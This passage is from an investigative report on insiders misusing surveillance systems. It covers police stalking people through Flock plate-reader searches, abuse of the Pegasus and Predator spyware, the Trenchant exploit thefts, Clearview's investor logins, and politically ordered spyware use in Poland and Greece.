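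Many officers don't enter a plausible label. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the institute found that officers had entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

### Charges and convictions

Steffman died before his trial, and the institute's November list still showed the other three officers as charged, with no verdict. All four cases therefore remain prosecutors' allegations. The table lists six cases in which a court has convicted an officer or accepted a plea.

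| Place | Plea or verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside County, California | Jury convicted on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to data | 6 years in prison |
| Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania | Guilty plea to stalking and official oppression | About 11 months in jail |
| Kechi, Kansas | Guilty plea to computer crime and stalking | 18 months' probation |
| Orange City, Florida | No-contest plea to unauthorised use of computers | 5 years' probation and a $618 fine |
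| Niceville, Florida | No-contest plea to computer misuse, stalking and battery | Probation |
| Costa Mesa, California | Guilty plea to several charges | Not reported |

The two officers who went to prison or jail were accused of much more than searching a database. Prosecutors said the Riverside deputy had followed his former fiancée around town and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom. A police report said the Pennsylvania officer had confronted his wife with a gun and shoved her and her four-year-old son, an account he disputes. Their punishments therefore make it hard to tell what sentence a court would give an officer for the searches alone.

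In some states the searches may not be a crime. At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers an offence. Idaho has not, and its attorney general brought no charges against a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car hundreds of times. The sheriff said he had been checking the system's reliability.

The institute says that nearly all the officers on its list faced criminal charges and lost their jobs, while the NSA's inspector general identified no prosecutions among his 12 cases. But police are probably less strict than this suggests, because the institute relies heavily on news reports, and an arrest makes news far more often than a reprimand. Its list does include a Texas lieutenant whose only reported punishment was a two-day suspension.

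### Reading the logs from outside

State public-records laws let anyone ask a police department for its search logs. Several departments answered such requests without blacking out the plates. Because each log also held copied entries from other agencies, a few such releases exposed searches by thousands of departments. Cris van Pelt put the files into a website, Have I Been Flocked, where drivers can check whether police have searched for their plate. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, the site held more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches.

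The site let victims check their suspicions without asking the officer's own department. In Milwaukee, a woman and her former partner found that an officer she was dating had allegedly searched for their cars nearly 180 times in two months. He resigned after prosecutors charged him, and the department took Flock access away from most of its officers. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an officer learned through the site that he had been looking for her.

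Journalists used the logs differently, looking for odd patterns across a whole department, such as one plate that an officer had searched hundreds of times. A Post reporter's discovery set off the investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. Reporters at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, noticed patterns that led to the arrest of a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. This method works even when the officer has lied about the reason for the searches, because the log still shows the repetition, but it would miss an officer who looked someone up once.

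The same releases also exposed the targets of active police investigations, so Flock and the police had a real grievance. Flock threatened the site through its web hosts. In December 2025 it removed officers' names, plates and typed reasons from the copies that other agencies receive, according to an e-mail quoted in van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025). Van Pelt has an obvious interest, but Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes the masked fields in detail. Only the agency that ran the search now keeps the full entry, so if a neighbouring chief is stalking someone, other departments can no longer see it in their own logs.

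Publicity also made some officers more guarded. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* reported that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area warned officers to be "as vague as permissible" when giving reasons for searches. The warning was meant to keep information from the public, but supervisors also read those reasons when they audit searches.

Outsiders can still request a department's own log, which has the names and plates. Flock advises agencies to consider blacking out plates, reasons and case numbers before releasing it. Reporters were still finding cases of misuse through these requests in September 2026.

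### Why cases rose in 2026

The number of known cases grew severalfold in 2026. Some of the increase may reflect more misuse, since Flock's network has grown quickly and the institute says most of the incidents it has found happened since 2024. But the institute's list grew far faster between April and November than the number of officers with logins could have, so most of the increase probably comes from more people looking for misuse.

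One reason is a tool called Audit Assistance, which Flock released in April. It scans searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated lookups of one plate or bursts of activity at night, and alerts the agency's administrators. Police Magazine described checking logs before then as "manual, tedious, and reactive".

Police in Shively, Kentucky, switched the tool on in May. It immediately flagged about 1,200 searches for one plate and more than 800 for another, according to WDRB, a local television station. Both cars were linked to the mother of an officer's child. The officer had given a drug investigation as his reason for the searches, and he now faces criminal charges. The searches went back to 1 January, so the misuse had gone on for four months, but the department learned of it within a day or so of starting to look.

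Georgia accounts for 21 of the roughly 90 entries on the institute's stalking list, though it has only about 3% of the American population. The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* reports that Ingraham believed the tool had reached Georgia first, which would explain why departments there were firing several officers at a time. The police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches. Georgia's share may also be high because Flock started in Atlanta, and because Georgia is one of the states where misusing a plate reader is a crime, so cases there more readily end in an arrest.

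Flock could answer the question from its logs. It says it keeps search records permanently, so it could run its tool over several years of old searches and count the suspicious ones per user for each year. It has not published such a count.

### Why 1 in 2,800 is not the rate of misuse

Fifty officers is about 0.04% of Flock's 140,000 active users, or 1 in 2,800. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Flock, compared the number of cases with the hundreds of thousands of officers nationwide. He called the number "infinitesimally small" and the issue "truly a nonissue".

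The figure is better read as a rough minimum, because it leaves out every officer who hasn't been caught and depends on how much checking is done. The institute's list of about 90 would make it about 1 in 1,600, even though that list covers only searches for romantic interests. An officer in Niceville, Florida, fired for 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief said an audit had found only one offender. The officer had reason to spread the blame and his chief to limit it, and neither offered figures.

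Other errors make misuse look more common than it is. Some of the 50 officers may be innocent, and four used other companies' readers, so they don't belong in a comparison with Flock's users. The cases also span several years, and officers will have joined and left in that time, so more than 140,000 people must have held a login. These corrections are probably small next to the undetected cases, but nobody knows how many of those there are. Estimating the number would require someone independent to check the searches of a random sample of officers against case files.

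### Flock's defence

Langley argues that the prosecutions show his company's safeguards working. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post. Ulevitch said that about 40 officers had faced discipline or charges that they would otherwise have escaped.

The logs do matter, because without them Bakely would have had only a few text messages, and prosecutors in many cases would have had little to show a jury. But a log that can prove misuse after somebody complains may not reveal it beforehand. Braselton's log recorded Steffman's searches for 13 months without anyone acting on it. Langley's claim that Flock "found" such officers fits Shively and Albany much better than it fits most of the earlier cases, which came to light through victims.

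The ACLU (2026) argued that unless somebody knows how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell from the arrests whether Flock's tools catch 95% of them or 5%. It called for an independent evaluation. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina, told the Post that Flock offered only "a performance of accountability".

Until the summer of 2026, many agencies did not use the safeguards Flock gave them. Only about a quarter had switched on Audit Assistance when the Post published its investigation. Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would make the optional settings compulsory, but that they had not.

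### The changes of August 2026

On 13 August, about a week after the Post's investigation, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that several of these settings would become compulsory. Every police customer must adopt Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Officers must also enter a case code for every search except emergency ones, which the system will flag for review. Flock plans to lock out users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them.

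Case codes should help somewhat. An officer can still type in the number of an unrelated case, but a reviewer can check a number against a file, which is impossible with "inv" or "welfare". Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that the requirement would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a department that cared enough to look. The ACLU was more sceptical in its later response to Flock's announcement, writing that when Flock had earlier tried to block certain kinds of search based on the stated reason, officers found they could type "hehehe" and go ahead.

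Making Audit Assistance compulsory is probably the more important change, because the tool checks what officers do rather than what they say they are doing. Flock keeps its detection criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them, which is reasonable but also prevents outsiders from judging the tool. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism" and said the tool should not replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

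The alerts still go to the agency's own administrators. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, so an alert about a chief like Steffman could go to him. Langley said he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or supervision by outside agencies. *Clocking Flock*, in the trade magazine *Security Management*, likewise noted that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them.

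Flock also cut the default time it keeps plate data from 30 days to seven. Colwell (2026), in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?*, describes the deletion as automatic and irreversible. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they change them, and agencies can keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

A seven-day limit would be a real obstacle for an officer who wants to know where someone was last month. It would do much less against one who searches every day, as many of the accused officers allegedly did, because daily searches add up to a continuous record. It also wouldn't limit a hot list, which reports new sightings as they happen.

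Search logs last much longer than the plate data. Langley wrote in 2025 that the system permanently keeps each search and the reason given for it. An auditor can therefore find a suspicious search years later, but the system will usually have deleted the plate data by then, so the log may show that an officer looked for a car without showing what the officer learned.

It is too early to know whether the changes work. The deadline for the compulsory features is the end of December 2026, and nobody has published an independent test of Audit Assistance. Langley has said only that its reviews have been linked to the arrests of several officers. If the tool works, the number of known cases should rise again in 2027 as the remaining agencies switch it on.

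## Court filings, leaks and reporting: staff and investors of companies that sell surveillance tools

Companies that build surveillance tools have their own insiders. Technicians install and repair the equipment, executives can access everything the company makes, and founders sometimes give logins to potential investors. No inspector general oversees them. Most spyware customers are governments that hide their purchases, so outsiders can't request search logs as drivers did with Flock's. The evidence comes from interviews with former employees, a leaked training video, a guilty plea and documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

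### The NSO employee in the Emirates

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can break into an up-to-date phone, sometimes without the owner touching anything. The operator can then read messages, follow the phone's location and switch on its camera and microphone. NSO sells Pegasus to governments to fight terrorism and serious crime, though several have used it against journalists and opponents. In 2016 an NSO employee used it on a woman he knew, according to *NSO Employee Abused Phone Hacking Tech to Target a Love Interest*, a 2020 article by the technology news site Motherboard.

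The site cited four unnamed sources. One former employee described the incident and another confirmed it. A third person confirmed parts of the account, and a fourth said only that an NSO employee had abused the system.

NSO had sent the man to the United Arab Emirates to give a client technical support. While there, he broke into the client's office and used its Pegasus system. Pegasus takes little skill to use, since for some attacks the operator only has to enter a phone number. The client received an alert about a login outside office hours and investigated. The authorities detained him and NSO fired him, two of the sources said. Motherboard did not report whether he got into the woman's phone or whether anyone told her.

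The alert relied on a simple time-of-day rule, and it worked because he came when the office was closed. A support technician at the console on a weekday afternoon would have looked normal. The alert went to the client, and nothing in the account suggests that NSO noticed anything itself.

NSO's leaders then held a meeting to tell staff about the incident. The company began screening customer-facing employees more rigorously and added biometric checks to limit the system to authorised users. These checks stop people from using someone else's login, but they don't stop an authorised technician from choosing the wrong target. One former employee said that, technically, "there was nothing stopping me" from using Pegasus against anyone. Another said there was no real protection, because "the technical people will always have access".

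John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, asked who else NSO staff might have targeted using customers' equipment. That would be hard to find out even by examining an infected phone. NSO gives each customer its own attack accounts and web domains, which researchers use to identify the customer behind an attack. If a visiting technician used a customer's system, the traces would point to the customer.

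### How much of Pegasus NSO runs

NSO has long maintained that only its clients operate Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the company over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, and the case produced sworn testimony and internal documents that NSO had fought to keep sealed. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* quoted WhatsApp's lawyers as writing that "NSO's customers' role is minimal". Josh Shaner, who had worked for NSO's American affiliate, testified that a customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. An NSO spokesman repeated that only clients operated the system and said no employee had access to the intelligence it gathered.

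These accounts are partly compatible, because the two sides mean different things by "operating". Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus*, a technical analysis from July 2026, used the court exhibits to work out who runs which part. The dashboard where operators choose targets and read the results is on the customer's premises, as are the servers that store the stolen data. NSO runs most of the systems between the dashboard and the victim's phone. Its White Services team registers the accounts and domains that deliver the attacks and buys relay servers, apparently often with cryptocurrency, to hide the customer's location. A separate operations centre monitors customers' systems around the clock for faults and signs of exposure.

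NSO's equipment carries out every attack, but that doesn't mean its staff see whom a customer is attacking. In a 2018 product description, NSO told customers that its support centre could see security alerts but "cannot view any collected target or operational-related data". This was a reassurance to buyers, and no outsider has been able to check it. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, told OCCRP for *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (2026) that there was no public evidence that NSO had direct access to the collected data. But he added that NSO acknowledges connecting remotely for technical support, with the customer's approval, and that this appears to give support staff "deep access" to the customer's servers.

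Etienne Maynier of Human Rights Watch pointed out that NSO says it can't see the list of targets, yet has several times firmly denied that particular people were on it. NSO may have asked its clients, but in that case its denials depended on the clients telling the truth.

A former Moroccan intelligence officer told OCCRP that his agency had to go through NSO to change the spyware's settings on an infected phone, for instance to record a meeting at a particular hour. The reporters found no sign that NSO staff had entered targets by hand, and they thought the process he described was consistent with an automated one, so his account does not show that NSO employees carried out these requests themselves.

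NSO's employees did have working copies of Pegasus in house, however. The exhibits refer to systems called Sales 3 and Sales 6, which sales staff used to demonstrate Pegasus to prospective clients. In May 2019 one such demonstration targeted a sales representative's own American phone number. It failed, and the representative sent a screenshot to the operations centre. NSO bars most customers from attacking American numbers, but Amnesty International thinks the demonstration systems were probably exempt. The known targets on these systems were mostly test phones. Still, a sales system has no client to receive an alert like the one that caught the man in the Emirates.

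The exhibits give the most detail about controls on customers. Analysts see only the cases a supervisor has assigned to them, and the licence limits how many phones a customer can infect and in which countries. NSO also appears to have a system called Abuse Prevention, which manages limits such as how often a customer can attack the same person. Despite the system's name, these limits exist to keep the target from discovering the attack.

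### Remote access to Predator systems

Intellexa sells a rival spyware product, Predator, and its support staff seem to have had access to customers' systems without asking each time. The evidence is a training video leaked to the news organisations Inside Story and Haaretz and to the WAV Research Collective. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes the video, and Amnesty's technical staff confirmed with high confidence that the leaked files were genuine.

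In the video, from mid-2023, an instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-access program, to connect to a Predator system code-named Eagle. When someone asks whether this is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". Nothing on the screen suggests that the customer had approved the connection. TeamViewer's menu lists at least ten customers, all under code names, though some of their systems may no longer have been active.

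The instructor then spends about half an hour browsing the system's logs. One set of entries records a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, along with the target's internet address and the phone's software versions. When the instructor switches windows, a login page appears with the username "cyop" already filled in. Amnesty International identified the page as part of the customer's dashboard, where operators add targets and read what the spyware has collected.

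Amnesty concluded from this that Intellexa's staff could reach the part of the network that held victims' photos and messages. That conclusion is reasonable given how the system was connected, but nobody in the video logs in to the dashboard or opens a victim's data. Amnesty also cautioned that the recording can't establish such access for every customer or at all times. There is some evidence that the access was routine. Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, which roughly matches the number of active Predator customers suggested by Amnesty's scans from around that September.

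Some remote access is unavoidable, because the product is complicated and breaks. Intellexa could have limited it to technical logs, or required the customer to approve each session. The username, "Cyop", is short for Cyber Operations Platform, one of the dashboard's names, so it probably doesn't identify a person. If several people shared the account, the customer's records could not have shown who did what.

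Haaretz asked Intellexa whether it could access customers' systems after installation, whether customers approved this, and whether any technical limits applied. A lawyer for Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied with a letter that didn't answer these questions but said Dilian was not guilty of any crime and had never run a "cyber system" in Greece or any other country.

No public evidence shows an Intellexa employee using this access for personal purposes. The video shows only that employees had the opportunity, and that customers may not have known about it.

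### The executive who sold the tools

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and writes exploits, the code that uses those flaws to break in. It sells these to the American government and close allies. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors named neither company, but reporters identified them as Trenchant and Operation Zero. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury has since sanctioned Operation Zero.

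The dates below come mainly from court records, as reported in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) and *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, both from journalist Kim Zetter's site, Zero Day.

| Date | What Williams did |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Contacted the broker as "John Taylor" and negotiated about $240,000 for the first tool |
| December 2023 | Signed a contract worth $2 million for another |
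| October 2024 | Became general manager; Trenchant learned of a leak, and he oversaw the internal inquiry |
| February 2025 | Suspended a developer, whom the company later fired |
| June 2025 | Signed a $500,000 contract and sent the code days before meeting the FBI |
| 2 July 2025 | Told FBI agents how an insider could most easily have stolen the code |
| 6 August 2025 | Confessed when agents showed him contracts and payment receipts |
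| 29 October 2025 | Pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets |
| 24 February 2026 | Received a sentence of 87 months in prison |

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. This protects well against hackers but poorly against a manager with a portable hard drive. Williams copied the tools at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent them to the broker in encrypted form. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the secure network, so he could have seen anyone examining the logs for signs of theft.

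His part in the leak inquiry made this worse. A company investigator working under his supervision concluded that nobody had compromised the network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Williams suspended the developer on a video call. The developer told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits, and learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, to which he had no access. Prosecutors said Williams stood idly by while the developer took the blame. Uren (2025), on the legal site Lawfare, also noted that Williams was in charge of the inquiry and that the fired developer believes he was a scapegoat. Neither prosecutors nor Williams has said that Williams framed the developer deliberately, and Zetter raises this only as a possibility.

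Trenchant's own controls don't appear to have caught the theft. The first warning came from the FBI, which told the company that a foreign broker had some of its tools. By then Williams had been selling for two and a half years. He sold at least one more tool even after he recognised his code in use by a South Korean broker.

It's hard to see what earlier vetting would have found. Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, and spent years in the industry before his first theft. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025. His lawyer and family told the court about depression, exhaustion and money worries, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury. Checks on his finances during his employment might have helped, since he spent more than $700,000 on holidays and made a $300,000 down payment on a house, though that spending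 was not clearly beyond his salary.

The contracts promised him up to $4 million, and he received about $1.3 million. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. That figure is his own estimate of the value of just two of the tools. Prosecutors sought $35 million in restitution and nine years in prison. The judge sentenced him to seven years and three months, and later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zero Day reported.

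Williams's sentence is longer than any the convicted police officers received for their use of licence-plate readers. He was charged with stealing from his employer, however, and the people whose phones or computers a buyer may have attacked with the tools had no part in the case. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* that foreign hackers had probably used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims". The statements that describe the harm are sealed. Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products and that his client had picked the ones least likely to do harm. Once the broker had the exploits, neither Trenchant nor Williams could control where they went.

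### Clearview's investors and their friends

Clearview AI's app identifies strangers by comparing a photograph with billions of others that the company copied from websites. In early 2020, under criticism, Clearview announced that the app was "available only for law enforcement agencies and select security professionals". In March 2020, the New York Times reported that the company's investors, clients and friends had been using it freely for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Clearview* reprints that report.

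John Catsimatidis, the billionaire owner of a New York grocery chain, was eating in a restaurant in October 2018 when his daughter came in with a man he didn't know. He asked a waiter to photograph the man and put the picture into Clearview. Within seconds he learned that his daughter's date was a venture capitalist from San Francisco, and he texted her the man's biography. "I wanted to make sure he wasn't a charlatan," he said. He knew about the app through a friend, Richard Schwartz, one of Clearview's founders. One of his shops did not try the technology for identifying shoplifters until the following summer.

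Hal Lambert, an investor from Texas, showed the Clearview app to friends and potential investors. When they asked how to get it, he told them they couldn't. *Clearview gave investors private access to biometric app* (Perala, 2020) reports that the venture capitalists David Scalzo and Doug Leone also had personal logins. Nicholas Cassimatis, an artificial intelligence expert, tested the app's accuracy for Clearview as a favour and kept it on his phone afterwards. He ran dozens of searches, often in bars. "It's like a parlour trick," he said, adding that he asked people's permission.

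Hoan Ton-That, another founder, replied that Clearview had given trial accounts to current and potential investors so that they could test the technology, "as part of the ordinary course of due diligence". This describes Lambert's demonstrations fairly well, but it poorly describes what Catsimatidis did, which was to check up on a stranger without their knowledge. But The Irish Times quotes no terms limiting what account holders could look up. People familiar with the company's fundraising said it offered access as a perk.

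The users seem not to have thought they were doing anything wrong. Several described their searches to a reporter under their own names, which almost never happens in the police or spyware cases. Their openness makes this the best-documented group of private searches by a vendor's associates, but it also suggests that the reporter heard mainly about searches people were happy to mention.

In May 2020 the ACLU and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law that protects biometric data such as faceprints. During the case Clearview ended all accounts held by users outside government. George Washington University's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* describes this as an attempt to avoid the court's jurisdiction. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*, the May 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private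 companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, paid or free, with narrow exceptions. It also ends the company's practice of giving trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge.

Under the signed order, which the ACLU (2022) published, the ban lapses if a change in the law would allow Clearview to sell to private users again.

A separate class action sought money for people whose faces are in Clearview's database. Clearview agreed to give them a stake that would pay out 23% of its value if it went public or was sold, but a federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. The judges objected to how the parties had reached the deal and to its unequal treatment of class members. They saw no substantive fault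 in its lack of an order restricting Clearview's conduct, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). So the limits on who may hold a login still depend on the 2022 settlement.

Clearview's government business has meanwhile grown. Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded it a $9.2 million contract in September 2025 (Biometric Update, *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*). Customs and Border Protection signed a one-year, $225,000 contract in February 2026 (BISI, a British research institute, *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*). The people with access today are therefore mostly government employees, and any misuse by them would resemble that of the police officers with Flock logins more than that of Catsimatidis.

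### Why so few cases are known

None of these companies has published how many of its people can reach a customer's system or how many it has disciplined. The known offenders and the number of users give a rough minimum rate of misuse for Flock, but both numbers are missing for the spyware vendors.

The evidence for the few known cases also varies greatly in quality. Williams admitted his thefts in court. The NSO employee's story comes from four anonymous sources, some of whom may have been repeating what they heard at a meeting where NSO's leaders told staff about the incident. NSO declined to speak about it on the record, so it didn't deny it. The WhatsApp exhibits are NSO's own documents and sworn testimony, which makes them strong evidence of how Pegasus worked, but they mostly date from 2018 to 2020. They are public because WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could afford years of litigation, which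 few spyware victims could.

Vendors have good reasons to keep quiet about misuse by their own staff, and the main one is legal. Amnesty International notes that a spyware company may become liable for misuse of its product if it takes part in operating it. NSO told a Thai court, in a case brought by an activist, that it "does not operate or utilize its products". Announcing that an employee had used Pegasus on a woman he knew would have undercut that defence. Scott-Railton called the incident "devastating" to NSO's claim that it could not carry out hacking itself.

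Customers also have little reason to publicize misuse. A government that buys spyware wants its targets kept secret, so it is unlikely to disclose that a visiting technician got into its system at night. If it learned that the vendor's support staff could browse its operations, it might buy elsewhere. Victims could object, but they usually don't know about the misuse.

Even a prosecution may reveal little. In the Williams case, the court filings identify the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8. The judge agreed to close the restitution hearing so that Trenchant and intelligence officials could speak freely, but the court then cancelled it. The public knows which company Williams stole from mainly because the developer he had suspended talked to a reporter.

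## Parliamentary inquiries and trials: misuse ordered by officials

Unlike a lone analyst, a minister who wants to spy on a rival may control the surveillance agency, the prosecutor who signs the request and the committee that reviews it, so the operation is logged as authorised. Most of what is known about such cases comes from foreign parliaments, victims who went to court and researchers who examined infected phones.

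The European Parliament ran the broadest inquiry. In July 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of journalists and researchers, reported on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus customers may have targeted. The Parliament set up a committee the following March. In its *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), the committee found "ample evidence" that several governments used spyware on critics and opponents for purely political purposes. A Parliament summary lists breaches of EU law in Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Cyprus. The Polish government eventually admitted buying spyware and defended its use as lawful, while the Greek government denies that the state ever had any.

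### Poland

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau acquired Pegasus in 2017, when the Law and Justice party was in government. It paid with 25 million zlotys from the Justice Fund, which the justice ministry runs to help victims of crime. Polish law allows the bureau to be funded only from the state budget, so the committee concluded that the purchase was illegal. That September, a deputy justice minister, Michał Woś, had asked members of parliament to approve a change to the fund's financial plan. They approved it and later said that nobody at the meeting had mentioned spyware.

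State auditors found the payment in 2018, but the government denied having Pegasus until January 2022. That month, a former head of the audit office showed two invoices to a Senate committee after the authorities had released him from his duty of secrecy.

Citizen Lab had detected infections in Poland in late 2017 but could not tell whose phones they were. In December 2021 it and the Associated Press named three targets. One was Krzysztof Brejza, a senator who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. His phone was attacked 33 times between 26 April and 23 October of that year, and the attacks stopped days after the vote. The others were Roman Giertych, a lawyer for the opposition leader Donald Tusk, and Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who had been investigating plans for a postal presidential election.

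Some uses were closer to the bureau's official job of investigating corruption. Pegasus infected the phone of Paweł Tamborski, a former deputy treasury minister, in February 2018, on the same day the bureau detained him over an alleged bribe in the sale of a chemicals company. A court ordered his release.

Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, denied that the government had used Pegasus for political purposes and linked Brejza to "suspected crimes", which Brejza denies. Nobody charged Brejza or called him in for questioning, and the committee inferred from this that the hacking had served no investigation. That inference is weak by itself, since many honest investigations end without charges. It is harder to explain why state television, during the campaign, broadcast texts that had allegedly been stolen from his phone and doctored. Material from a real criminal inquiry should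 not have reached a broadcaster, and the police and prosecutors took no action over how it got there.

The government told the committee that it was operating strictly within the law. Poland had most of the usual safeguards, and the table compares them with the committee's account of how they worked.

| Safeguard | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a judge | Required as a rule; in urgent cases a prosecutor could start and get approval within five days | Judges saw only what the agency and prosecutor sent, sometimes without the target's name or the method of surveillance |
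| Random choice of judge | A computer system allocated the requests | It worked only in office hours; at other times the agencies knew which judge was on call |
| Parliamentary committee | Government and opposition took turns in the chair until 2016 | Law and Justice took the chair permanently and had a majority |
| Audit office | Could report suspected crimes to prosecutors | The prosecutor-general was also the justice minister, whose ministry had paid for Pegasus |
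| Complaint by the target | Could appeal to a court if prosecutors refused to investigate | Prosecutors often avoided giving a formal refusal, which left nothing to appeal |

The account of the on-call judges comes from Wrzosek, who knew the system as a prosecutor but had also been a target of it. Her complaint got further than most because prosecutors formally refused it, which let her appeal. In September 2022 a Warsaw court ordered them to investigate, but in spring 2023 the committee found that they had done nothing meaningful since.

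The committee could not establish whether a judge had approved any of the known Pegasus attacks. Approval would have meant little, because the judges saw so little and dealt with several dozen requests a day. A time limit in a court order is also a weak restraint on spyware. An ordinary wiretap captures calls from the day it starts, whereas Pegasus can copy messages and files that were on the phone years before the order.

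Dominik Tarczyński, a Law and Justice member of the European Parliament, called the committee's findings "designed to confirm a prior assumption" and said the EU had no business interfering in national security, according to Polskie Radio. The committee was a political body, but its record of the Polish government's side is thin partly because the ministries declined to meet it. Law and Justice lost power later in 2023, and the new majority in the Sejm, the lower house, set up the inquiry that the party had blocked.

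### Greece

The Greek affair involves two kinds of surveillance. The National Intelligence Service, known as EYP, taps calls through the telephone companies, with prior approval from one of its own prosecutors. Intellexa's Predator spyware takes over the phone itself, and no Greek authority has admitted using it. In 2019 EYP came under the direct oversight of Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, and his nephew Grigoris Dimitriadis supervised it, according to *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case* (2026) in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

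Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, was a target of both. EYP tapped his phone from June to August 2020 on national security grounds, while he was investigating alleged misconduct connected with a bank. He asked the communications regulator whether anyone was tapping him, and EYP stopped the same day. Citizen Lab later confirmed that Predator had infected his phone in 2021. The International Press Institute's *Executives of spyware firm used to surveil journalist Thanasis Koukakis sentenced* (2026) describes the spyware as taking over as soon as the wiretap ended, but its dates leave a gap of at least four months.

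The cases of Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the centre-left opposition party PASOK, became public in 2022. Dimitriadis and the head of EYP lost their posts that August. Mitsotakis called the monitoring of Androulakis's phone a mistake and said he hadn't known about it. The government accepts that EYP tapped people, but says the taps were legal and that the state had nothing to do with Predator.

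The strongest evidence against the second part is the overlap between the targets. According to the press institute, about a third of the people whose phones Predator infected were under an EYP wiretap at the same time. That seems too many for coincidence, even though two unconnected operations might both target ministers and generals. But the institute acknowledges that nobody has found direct proof that EYP used Predator or asked anyone else to.

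The buyer of the spyware is also disputed. The Greek newspaper To Vima identifies the purchaser as Krikel, a private company linked to the businessman Giannis Lavranos. Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, said in a television interview in March 2026 that the firm supplies only governments and law enforcement agencies. In a defamation suit that he filed against Koukakis in Israel, he reportedly wrote that he had legally sold Predator to Greek state authorities. To Vima traced that report to Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, and the government's spokesman dismissed the filing as a lawyer's assertion. Dilian also has a motive to name the state as the customer, because he can then argue that the state did the spying.

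### The Athens verdict and what followed

On 26 February 2026, after 39 hearings, an Athens court convicted Dilian, Lavranos and two others connected with Intellexa, Sara Hamou and Felix Bitzios, of offences that included illegal access to data and violating the secrecy of communications. The prosecution initially alleged 116 targets, which the judge reduced to 87 victims after accounting for duplicates and removing people who had received only test messages. He also treated the attacks as separate offences rather than a single continuing offence, which helps explain why each defendant was sentenced to 126 years and eight months. The offences were misdemeanours, and none of the four can serve more than eight years. Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) notes that the sentences are suspended until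 the appeal.

The judge found that the four had acted with third parties, and he sent the file to prosecutors to consider other suspects and possible espionage. No official has faced charges. In 2024 the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor declared that "no government agency" was involved with Predator, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court chief prosecutor exonerates intel service of spyware attack*. Her successors have kept to that position. Konstantinos Tzavellas declined to reopen the case after the trial. In August 2026 his successor, Evangelos Bakelas, rejected four more requests, including one from a former prime minister, Antonis Samaras, who believes he was a target.

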